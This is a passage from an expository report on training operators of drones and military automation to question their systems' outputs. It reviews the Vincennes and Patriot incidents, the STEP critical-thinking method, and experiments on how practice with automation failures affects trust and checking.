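These checks would take place even without an alert. Gay's officers had no such checks when the Sentinel missed an attack. Operators who tried the system gave their opinions of it, but Elfar and colleagues would need to compare it with unscheduled checking to show that it helps operators catch more attacks.

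## Teaching operators to reason about conflicting evidence

An operator who notices that two feeds disagree still has to work out why. Training in "critical thinking" teaches operators a procedure for checking their first impression. They ask what else would have to be true if that impression were correct, look for evidence that doesn't fit, and judge whether they have time to resolve the conflict. Much of the research began after a disaster at sea in which the crew's reports contradicted the ship's data, which were correct.

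### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes after the ship detected it, the captain decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing everyone on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's accounts with the recordings from the ship's combat system.

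The first mistake was about the aircraft's identity. An operator read a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending a different code, but the operator had left the query aimed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

A crew member who relayed information about aircraft then began reporting that the supposed F-14 was descending towards the ship. The aircraft was an airliner, and it climbed throughout, reaching about 12,950 feet by the time the ship fired its first missile. The ship's later report listed it as descending at 7,800 feet. One controller who remembered that figure had seen it 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling.

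Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. If they had heard it on the same voice circuit, their agreement was not extra evidence, any more than agreement between displays that share one GNSS receiver would be. The captain's air-defence adviser could have seen on the console in front of him that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed the reports on without looking because he "had no reason to doubt them".

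Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit it. The investigators also considered that somebody might simply have confused range with altitude. They recommended research on stress in modern warships, and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wanted battle simulations to measure its effects on crews.

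*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) traces the Navy's research programme on decisions under stress to the Vincennes incident and the earlier attack on the USS Stark. The Stark's captain had judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire, and the ship was hit. Investigators listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on the Vincennes captain, so that earlier mistake may have contributed to his decision to fire on a harmless aircraft.

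### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that American units used it in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles. The other two began with a mistake by the system and destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

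The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, but operator training did not cover this. An Army inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement.

The F/A-18 was lost despite an attempt to give people more time. In Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the same Army psychologist describes how commanders put the launchers on standby after the first shooting, so that somebody could take a second look before firing. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The units were in automatic mode, so one fired at once. By this account, radio interference had created a false track, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it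 looked for a missile that did not exist. (Hawley's earlier report says that the system misclassified the aircraft itself.)

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The Army added oversight of firing decisions, had crews practice with incidents like those of 2003, and began teaching them to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

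*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, uses Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system to show how differently organisations can use the same technology. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the software, arguing that the Patriot malfunction arose from a disconnect between Army users and contractors and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. Both can be partly right, because a trained crew might question a bad classification but, with only ten seconds to decide, would still need software that makes fewer of them.

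The two cases also don't support a simple rule about whether to trust the system. The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner by relying on their combat system's data, but the Patriot crews relied on their system and shot down friendly aircraft. In both cases, people needed a way to test a conclusion that everyone around them treated as settled.

### Building a story and trying to break it

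The best-described method for this came out of the Navy's research programme. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, analysed interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. Experienced officers recognised familiar patterns quickly, as less experienced ones did, but were more likely to notice when a situation did not quite fit any pattern. The training turns their habits into a cycle called STEP:

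1. **Story.** Take the current explanation seriously and work out what should have happened already, what should be happening now and what should happen next if it is true.
2. **Test.** Compare the story with the evidence. Look for gaps and conflicts, and try to explain each conflict without abandoning the story.
3. **Evaluate.** List the assumptions needed to save the story. If they are too far-fetched, start again with a different one.
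4. **Plan.** Act on the best story, but prepare for its being wrong.

One of the incidents took place in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An unidentified aircraft appeared at close range, headed for a US ship and did not answer the radio, then began to circle. The ship's tactical action officer thought it was hostile. An attacker had no obvious reason to circle in plain view with its radar off, so he assumed its radar had broken. The captain suggested it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, flying the triangular pattern that signals a return to the fleet. The triangle was badly formed, so he also had to assume that the pilot was flying badly, but he found that easier to believe than an attacker circling with a broken radar. He was right, though he had kept watching the aircraft and readied weapons in case he was wrong.

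Cohen and colleagues compare explaining away conflicting evidence to stretching a spring. One awkward fact may have an innocent explanation, but after the officer has explained away several, the spring snaps back and all of them count against the story again.

They prefer this method to calculating probabilities because an average such as "70% hostile" gives an officer nothing to visualise and hides the disagreement that produced it. This criticism applies more to how people use Bayes' rule than to the rule itself. A calculation can include the possibility of a broken radio, but only if someone has thought of it.

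The instructor asks the trainee to imagine a crystal ball that is never wrong. After the trainee states a conclusion, the instructor says the crystal ball shows that it is false, even though the evidence is real. The trainee must explain how that could be. The instructor then says that this explanation is also wrong, and the trainee has to find another.

In one exercise, two Iranian fighters circle near a US cruiser in broad daylight, which does not look like an attack. The instructor says that the fighters are hostile anyway, and the trainees suggest that they might be preparing to fire from a distance. When the instructor says this is wrong, the trainees suggest that the fighters might be creating a diversion, then that they might be waiting for other aircraft. The instructor then says that the fighters are not hostile, and the trainees have to explain why the fighters keep locking their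 radar onto the ship. The fighters might be testing it, or they might be harassing the Americans, which is what the captain in the real incident concluded.

According to Cohen and colleagues, trainees begin to look for exceptions without the crystal ball after about half an hour of practice. The exercise counters the habit of seeking support for a first idea, which researchers thought they saw in the Florida student pilots. It is not meant to make trainees doubt everything, and they may become more confident in their original conclusion after trying several alternatives and finding them worse.

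The method depends on what trainees already know about the subject. A trainee who has never heard of replayed video cannot suggest it as an explanation, even after repeating the crystal ball exercise many times. Drone operators therefore need to learn how each feed works and fails before this practice will help them much.

### A pond that is missing from the video

Suppose a fire service is using a drone to find water near a heath fire. The map shows the drone 100 m above a pond about 40 m across, but the video shows only dry grass. The status message reads "navigation normal". Two water tankers will reach the turning for the pond in four minutes.

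The operator's first explanation is that the drone is reporting the wrong position. The camera points straight down with a 60-degree field of view, so the drone would have to be about 80 m to one side for the whole pond to be out of the picture. In the crystal ball exercise, the operator must then assume that the position is correct and find another explanation for the grass.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Cheapest check |
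|---|---|---|
| The video comes from another drone | The label on the video names that drone | Read the label |
| The video is frozen or replayed | The picture does not respond to commands | Move the camera slightly |
| The camera is tilted | The angle reading is about 41 degrees or more from vertical | Read the angle |
| The pond has dried up | Other landmarks are where the map puts them | Point the camera at the nearest mapped road junction |
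| The whole map is misaligned | Landmarks were already out of place at take-off | Look back at the recorded video of the launch site |
| The drone's position is false | Landmarks matched at take-off but do not match now | Combine the junction and launch-site checks |

The status message barely helps, because it fits every row, including a false position that has drifted slowly.

The order of the checks matters. The operator first reads the label and the angle, which takes a few seconds and changes nothing. Moving the camera takes a little longer but tests two explanations, since neither a replay nor another drone's video would respond to the command. Checking the junction comes next because it distinguishes a dry pond from a wrong position without sending the drone anywhere.

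Suppose the label is right, the picture responds and the camera points straight down. The junction is not where the map puts it, although the launch site matched the map at take-off. An operator who still believes the pond is dry would also have to assume that the junction has moved. A false position would explain both discrepancies with one assumption.

The operator tells the tanker crews not to use the drone's coordinates, then looks for the pond by following visible roads. If the operator is wrong and the coordinates are correct, the tankers lose a few minutes, whereas tankers sent to the wrong place might lose much more. As in the three-drone search, the operator avoids ordering a hover or an automatic return.

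### Tests with naval officers

Cohen and colleagues tested their training in two studies. In the first, 40 officers at a Navy school in Newport, Rhode Island, received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, 35 officers from several services received four hours of training at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The second study had no control group, so the only comparison was of the same officers before and after training.

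All the officers watched simulated encounters on a warship's display before and after the training. Each encounter paused three times while they answered written questions about one of the aircraft or ships. They had to judge its intent, suggest alternatives, list and explain evidence against a given view, and say what they would do.

| Measure at each pause | First study: untrained and trained | Second study: before and after |
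|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence identified | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Explanations for the conflict | 0.40 and 0.68 (not significant) | 2.57 and 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 and 3.6 (not significant) | 2.69 and 3.79 |
| Officers who made a contingency plan for engaging | 6% and 13% | Not analysed |
| Agreement with an expert, in one of two scenarios | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% (significant at one pause only) |

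Cohen and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics for conflicting evidence imply a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations between the groups in the first study. In the second study, the average gain was about 0.95 times the standard deviation of the officers' individual gains. The two figures are not directly comparable, but both seem fairly large for such a short course.

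In the second study, the officers' arguments also became broader. The share of arguments based only on a contact's movements fell from 61% to 51%, as officers considered motives and opportunities more often. An expert who did not know which answers came from trained officers rated the arguments about as highly after training as before, so the officers were not just writing more. The training also did not appear to make them less confident.

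There is less evidence that training improved accuracy. In each study, agreement with the expert improved in one of the two scenarios and did not change in the other. The expert had also designed the scenarios, so trained officers might have learned to think like the people who wrote the test. In the first study, agreement improved in a scenario where an aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Trained officers were more inclined to offer the aircraft help and less inclined to threaten it, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

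Cohen and colleagues explicitly asked officers to list conflicting evidence and suggest alternatives, so that untrained officers would know as well as trained ones what was expected. This made the comparison fairer. But it means that the studies measured how well officers could do these things when asked, rather than whether they would think of doing them unprompted, as the crew of the Vincennes would have had to do when considering altitude.

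The officers also answered while the simulation was paused, and could not manoeuvre their ship, question the contact or fire. The test, given soon after training, covered the intentions of people in other aircraft and ships and did not require the officers to find a false sensor reading. The studies make it plausible that a few hours of practice would help a drone operator think of more and better explanations for a mismatch, but they do not show that the operator would make the right check in time.

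Later work has extended the approach but has not filled these gaps. *Critical thinking in tactical decision games*, a Dutch pilot study, combined the approach with short tactical problems and reported that the training met its objectives. Global Cognition describes an experiment in which students trained on decisions about crimes also did better on decisions about traffic offences. The result is encouraging for a method meant to work across subjects, but neither task involved a moving vehicle or a faulty feed.

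### Proposals for Patriot crews and drone swarms

Other researchers have worked out what supervisors of automated systems should learn but have not yet tested a course. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators. They asked each to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission.

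Not understanding how the system works ranked first, averaging 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, even though it was central to official explanations of the 2003 shootings. Many soldiers thought training had dealt with it by stressing the consequences of a wrong shot. The most technically expert group worried more about automation bias, but the groups were too small for a meaningful comparison.

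The interviews suggest that the two problems are closely connected. Soldiers may know perfectly well that they should question the system and still accept its mistakes, because they do not know which faults could produce the picture on the screen. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes:

1. Measure supervisory skills directly, as well as outcomes such as missiles destroyed.
2. Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, along with its limits, instead of adding more procedures.
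3. Help them form a mental model early in training of how the system, crew and chain of command fit together.
4. Use discussions of scenarios, away from the equipment, to practise predicting the later consequences of an action.
5. Teach crews established ways to divide work and communicate, so that they do not have to discover them by trial and error.
6. Show crews which data and messages they need for an accurate shared picture, and where these come from.
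7. Train operators in each other's roles before deployment.

The second and fourth changes bear most directly on conflicting evidence. An operator who knows that the status message depends on GNSS can predict what it will show during a slow drift, and will not be reassured by it. The fourth change could also take little time and effort. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) recommends short written problems because full military exercises take too much of both to repeat often. The missing pond exercise would fit on one page. But all seven changes are still proposals, based on interviews with soldiers and on earlier research.

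Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment make a similar proposal for people who supervise groups of surveillance drones. In *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, they argue that besides receiving instruction about the drones' abilities, operators should work through short scenarios, or vignettes, and plan for what might change.

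The vignettes would vary in how many things the operator has to consider and how fast they change. For example, civilians might move into an area where the drones are observing military targets. Trainees would first learn what the drones can do on their own in each kind of situation, then how this changes with conditions. Finally, they would plan and carry out simulated missions, deciding when to intervene, and receive feedback on the results.

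This would give operators practice in the last step of the STEP cycle, planning for a story to fail. However, the vignettes that Stensrud and colleagues describe are about changing surroundings, so a designer would have to add false feeds. They also propose an experiment using Valkyrie, an experimental Norwegian drone system. The experiment, as outlined, would vary the automation and autonomy of a decision aid, so it would not show whether operators trained with vignettes did better than operators trained without them.

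### Whether there is time to think

One objection is that people in a crisis cannot stop to tell stories. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued this when he defended the Vincennes captain in the U.S. Department of Defense report. He wrote that crews cannot check every piece of data in battle and that commanders have to act on the weight of evidence. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and he was fighting gunboats at the same time.

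Cohen and colleagues accept part of this. Their training teaches officers to think further only when the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual or does not fit together. If any of these conditions is missing, the officer should probably act at once. Among the officers they interviewed, less experienced ones stopped thinking once their ship came within the theoretical range of an enemy's weapons. More experienced ones asked at what distance this enemy had actually fired in the past and what it would have to do before firing, which often gave them more time to think.

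Thinking further may also mean making just one well-chosen check. On the Vincennes, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. General Crist pointed out that a quick look at the console would have shown the aircraft climbing, and he thought the false report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. Nobody can settle that now, but there was easily enough time for the check.

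The reply is much weaker for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In under ten seconds, an operator might make one query but could hardly build and compare two stories. The crew has to do most of the thinking beforehand, by learning which objects the system confuses and deciding what to check if one appears. Even a plan made in advance can be as dangerous as a bad classification if the people using it do not understand the system. The plan to keep launchers on standby failed because an officer either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

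Drone operators often have more time than either crew. A position drifting by half a metre a second takes more than two and a half minutes to move 80 m, and the checks for the missing pond take perhaps a minute. But if the video shows a power line straight ahead, the operator may have ten seconds and should steer clear by camera before asking why the map looks different. An instructor can train this judgement by running the same fault with different amounts of time. In the short version, a trainee fails if the drone reaches the power line while they are still listing explanations, even if one of them is correct.

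## How practice with failures changes trust in automation

The checks in the missing-pond example begin only when the operator suspects a problem. How carefully operators look for problems when everything seems normal depends partly on how much they trust the machine. An instructor who wants trainees to keep checking can tell them that the system sometimes fails, or make it fail while they are using it. A warning takes only a minute, whereas staging a failure requires a simulator and some planning. Both methods teach trainees that the system is imperfect, but a warning alone doesn't show them what a failure looks like on the screen or how easily they can miss one.

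### A warning compared with an experience

Psychologists in Berlin compared the two methods using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until a valve blocks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Researchers can use the clicks to see what each person looked at. The operator also has to log a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at unpredictable times. Drone operators face a similar choice about whether to spend time checking a machine that is usually right.

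Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students for *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students first learned to find faults by hand. After being warned that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check it, they practised with it for an hour. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for one group but missed two for the other. An experimenter also told the second group after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults.

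In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults. It missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
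| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most of the students who had only heard the warning were unprepared for the first missed fault. On the second, they did about as well as the others, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. A drone operator is better off learning this in a simulator than during a search for a missing person.

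The groups had only about a dozen people each, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to easily attribute to chance. The students who experienced failures also received feedback on them, so an instructor who injects a failure and never mentions it might not get the same result. A trainee who overlooks the failure will think the system worked.

### Practice with one kind of failure

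Practice with missed faults did not help the students with the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by the same group, also with 24 participants, found that practice with wrong diagnoses was similarly limited. Participants who received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, but they did not look around more while the aid reported no fault. The participants who followed wrong advice tended to be those who had checked least.

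A later experiment with a similar simulation compared both kinds of failure and added a week's delay before the test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system. The system worked perfectly for some, misdiagnosed faults for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. After the delay, everyone took a three-hour test in which the system failed in both ways.

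People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. They may have concluded that the system could miss faults but was right whenever it named one. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The three kinds of training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. A trust questionnaire on the last day of a course may therefore be a poor predictor of how much operators will trust the real system after using it for an afternoon.

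Bahner and colleagues point out that it is desirable for people to distinguish between a system's functions, since one function can be reliable while another is not. This also means that instructors cannot use one type of failure to represent all of them. For example, a drone's classifier can fail to label a vehicle, or it can label a tractor as a truck. An operator who has practised only with missing labels has learned to search the video when there is no label, but may still accept a wrong label without checking the video. The course therefore needs at least one exercise for each type of error.

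### What an early failure changes

The Berlin group's larger experiment measured how long one bad experience affects people. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students operate the same spacecraft. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it.

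Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an early failure (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but would not have been if one more student in the second group and one fewer in the first had made the mistake. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference.

Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who saw no early failure came to trust the aid more over the first hour and a half. Students who saw an early failure lost trust sharply, regained it slowly and never trusted the aid as much as the other group did. They also opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other group, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

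The difference in checking was small but the difference in errors was large, and how people looked at the readings may explain some of this. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. In another experiment by the same research group, 11 of 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the error had slowed down when the readings did not fit, but those who missed it had not. This is another reason to ask drone trainees what the video showed, as well as logging whether they opened it.

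These results conflict less than they seem to with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Simple practice with a reliable aid gives people no reason to check it, so it is not surprising that such practice leaves them complacent. The early failure did not prevent automation bias entirely, since two people still followed the wrong diagnosis, but it appears to have cut such errors by more than three quarters. It came at most a couple of hours before the test, so the experiment does not show that the benefit would last until an operator's first week at work.

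### First impressions in drone missions

Two studies with simulated uncrewed aircraft suggest that an early failure can also make people reject good advice. Employees of CAE, a company that sells simulators and training, wrote both studies, with one co-author on the first from Perceptronics Solutions, which helped develop the drone interface. CAE funded the second study. Neither study tested a training course.

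In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 adults use drones to search a simulated Houston for 20 tornado survivors and deliver supplies to them. Five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each person ran four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. Software suggested flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good suggestions and poor ones, which might lead a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Nobody told the participants about the switching. They rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 as they worked.

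Participants inspected 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. They rejected 96 sets and accepted 23 without looking at them. Trust in the first three minutes averaged 2.98 when the suggestions were good and 2.66 when they were poor. Participants also rejected more good suggestions in missions that began with poor ones, an average of 2.68 compared with 2.05.

Some of those rejections may have been sensible. The software drew each path from the drone's position when it made the suggestion and did not update it, so if the operator accepted it late, the drone had to fly back to where the path began. A "good" suggestion could therefore become a poor one within a minute.

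Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful link between trust and mission performance. People found 91% of survivors with four drones and 83% with eight, but the search area also nearly doubled, so the extra drones may not have caused the drop.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied the same question in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with little or no flying experience used a tablet to control four uncrewed combat aircraft on a mission against air defences. In each of four missions, the aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each of five contacts. A score above 80% meant that participants should treat the contact as a real target rather than a decoy. Some scores were misleading, but participants could open each aircraft's own data to check them. After each decision,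 participants received a report on whether they had been right.

Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in the two that began with inaccurate scores. In each pair, accuracy stayed the same in one mission and changed in the other. Participants also followed the advice more often and identified more contacts correctly in the missions that began with accurate scores. Scielzo and Lin infer that early accuracy anchored people's trust, which then changed little when accuracy changed.

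The experiment can't really show that, because in both missions where accuracy changed, the first three scores were of one kind and the last two of the other. The early kind was therefore also more common, and average trust would lean towards it even if participants had adjusted at once. A better test would give two good scores followed by three bad ones. The paper's table and text also give different orders of accuracy for two of the four missions. The results make sense with the order in the text, but the order in the table would mean that people put high trust in a system that was wrong every time.

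Scielzo and Lin also report that higher trust on a questionnaire after each mission went with better performance (r = 0.41 with correct identification). Trust ratings given during missions did not correlate significantly with performance. Accurate scores would raise both trust and performance, so the correlation doesn't mean that trust made people perform better.

The reports after each decision let participants quickly learn how far to trust the scores. Remote operators rarely get such feedback. They may never find out that they accepted a false position, and may even feel vindicated after rejecting a true one. In training, the debrief has to provide this feedback.

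The Berlin and CAE results together show that an early failure makes trainees check more carefully but may also lead them to reject sound advice for the rest of the session. It would be sensible for instructors to follow the failure with enough correct advice for trainees to see the system working again, and to score trainees on accepting that advice as well as on catching the failure.

### One drone's failure and trust in the others

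Operators who supervise several drones also have to decide what one drone's mistake implies about the rest. Psychologists call it the "pull-down effect" when one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in others that work well. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, looked for this effect in 161 students who supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy. The students could either look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding or accept the label without looking.

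Some students worked with four drones that were always right, while others worked with three that were always right and one that was right only 70% of the time. In each condition, some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer, while the rest received neither.

Without this information, students who had the unreliable drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. With it, their trust ratings matched the drones' real accuracy more closely, but their decisions improved only slightly. The Berlin experiments also showed that information alone had a limited effect on what people did.

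Fighter pilots did not show the same pattern in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, a study by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced pilots, some retired, flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. They watched four uncrewed aircraft for errors, reported any odd behaviour and chose one aircraft for a strike. In four scenarios, one aircraft was unreliable, which added to the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other three.

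The pilots' experience or the task may explain the difference. The pilots were told to watch each aircraft for errors, which encourages people to judge each one separately, while the students could accept labels without looking at the photographs. Thirteen pilots are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication.

Doubting the other drones is sometimes reasonable. It was a mistake in Shaw's experiment because the researchers had made three of the drones perfect, but in a real fleet, all four drones may run the same classifier. If one labels a tractor as a truck because the software handles tractors badly, the others will probably make the same error, but they won't if the cause is a cracked lens. An instructor could run the same wrong label twice, once with each cause, and ask the trainee which other drones to doubt. The trainee could start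 by checking whether a second drone gives the tractor the same label.

### When practice teaches the wrong expectation

Frequent simulated failures can become negative training, as some airline pilots in the Oxford study warned. After a course in which three out of ten runs contain a false position, trainees may call back drones that are working properly or spend so long checking that they neglect the search.

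Simulated false alarms may also teach trainees to ignore genuine ones. According to *Humans and Automation*, false alarms are a common reason people neglect automated systems. A course full of false alarms may create this habit before trainees have used the real system.

Repeated failures can also become too familiar. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied drivers in a simulator whose automated steering went wrong without any alert. They wanted to repeat some failures to measure responses accurately, but worried that drivers would become practised at these and start to predict them. They therefore repeated each of four standard failures six times and mixed these with 24 others that varied in severity and timing.

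Drone instructors could copy this mixture, using the standard failures to measure progress and the others to keep trainees from memorising the standard ones. But it would not show whether trainees stay alert. Every run in the driving experiment lasted 15 seconds and contained a steering error, even if some were negligible, while an operator at work may go weeks without a failure.

Sessions without failures, by contrast, raise trust. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the students' trust rose as the aid kept getting things right. A simulator can produce the same increase even if the real system is less reliable, because programmers decide how well the simulated automation works.

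Practice with automation failures matters for remote ship operation, where training is likely to depend heavily on simulators. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and recommends high-fidelity simulation for training operators. On highly automated ships, those operators mainly supervise from shore and serve as a backup when the automation fails. A simulator that reproduced the ship's handling and displays perfectly could still mislead them about the backup role if its collision avoidance never made a mistake, because they would finish the course trusting the real ship's automation more than they should.

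Instructors have good reasons to leave faults out of early sessions, when trainees are still learning the controls. But they can tell trainees that they are doing this, and can introduce a failure soon after trainees have learned the basics. They should also tell trainees how often such failures happen in service, if the rate is known. Since information did little to change the behaviour of Shaw's students, trainees probably also need some long runs in which the drones work properly and unnecessary checks slow them down.

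### When a check is worth its cost

How much an operator should check the machine depends on how often it fails, how long a check takes and how much harm an undetected failure does. Suppose an operator uses a drone to search for a missing walker and reports possible sightings to a rescue team on foot. Before each report, the operator can compare the drone's map position with a landmark in the video. This check takes half a minute and detects 80% of false positions. If the team acts on a false position, it loses 50 minutes.

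Let p be the share of sightings with a false position, d the chance that a check reveals it, L the time lost if nobody notices and c the time that a check takes. A check saves pdL minutes on average, so it pays when pdL is greater than c. The break-even rate is

p* = c / (dL) = 0.5 / (0.8 × 50) = 1.25%

or one sighting in 80. The table shows the time lost over 1,000 sightings by the same operator in two areas, one quiet and one with frequent spoofing.

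| | Quiet area: 0.2% false | Spoofed area: 5% false |
|---|---|---|
| False positions | 2 | 50 |
| Time lost without checks | 100 minutes | 2,500 minutes |
| Time lost with a check every time | 520 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

An operator trained on a course full of failures might check every sighting, which is undertrust in the quiet area and wastes 420 minutes there. An operator trained on a course in which nothing went wrong might never check, which is overtrust in the spoofed area and wastes 1,500 minutes.

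The break-even rate depends on how much time false positions and false doubts waste. If the check also makes the operator doubt 5% of correct positions, and each doubt takes four minutes to resolve, the rate rises to about 1.7%. If a false position would waste ten hours of the team's time instead of 50 minutes, and the check raises no false doubts, the rate falls to about 0.1%, and checking every sighting saves time even in the quiet area. When a life may depend on the answer, operators should check far more often than they would if they considered only the drone's failure rate.

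The calculation also treats each sighting as separate, although a spoofed drone may report false positions for the rest of its flight. One check can then keep the operator from relying on several later false reports. An operator who checks every tenth sighting spends a tenth of the time that checking them all would take, but could pass up to nine false positions to the team before the next check.

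Operators in the field will rarely know the probability that a drone's information is false. They can learn what raises it, such as a report of nearby interference, an alert or a disagreement between two drones. An instructor could test whether trainees respond to these signs by running the same search twice and reporting interference in only one briefing. The instructor would score how much the trainee's checking changes, because a trainee who checks every sighting in both runs has not adjusted to the risk.

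## Training people and autonomous teammates together

A lone operator can compare the map with the video because both are on the same desk, but in many crews they belong to different people. Suppose that a crew is searching for a missing walker with a drone flown by a software agent. The planner has the map, and the camera operator has only the video. The agent reports by text message that the drone is on course for the quarry. The camera operator sees a reservoir pass below but, without a map, doesn't know that it is off the route. The planner knows that there is no water on the way to the quarry but can't see the video. Together they have enough information to expose the false report, but neither has any reason to doubt it.

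The planner will not think to ask about a reservoir that should not be there, so the camera operator has to mention it unprompted. On the Vincennes, the air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console, but nobody in this crew can do the same. They depend on a habit of telling each other what they see, and the agent's behaviour may strengthen or weaken that habit.

### A drone crew with a scripted pilot

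Researchers at Arizona State University study such crews in a simulated ground station for one drone. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), three crew members photograph ground targets and communicate by text chat. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot each target and its restrictions, such as a maximum airspeed. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera's zoom and shutter speed. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough for them to move on. If one crew member is late, the other two have to wait.

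The researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was "synthetic", a computer program with limited language. In fact, the pilot was a member of the research team following a script in another room. Psychologists call this the Wizard of Oz method. It let the researchers make the supposed program fail the same way for every crew, which would be difficult with real software.

An earlier experiment with the same station, summarised in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019), suggested that a pilot's habits can spread to the rest of the crew. Crews led by an experienced human pilot performed best, while crews with a synthetic pilot and ordinary all-human crews did not differ significantly. But the crews with a synthetic pilot requested more information and volunteered less. The synthetic pilot did not anticipate what its teammates needed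 to know, and the people seemed to respond by doing the same.

### Three ways to prepare a crew

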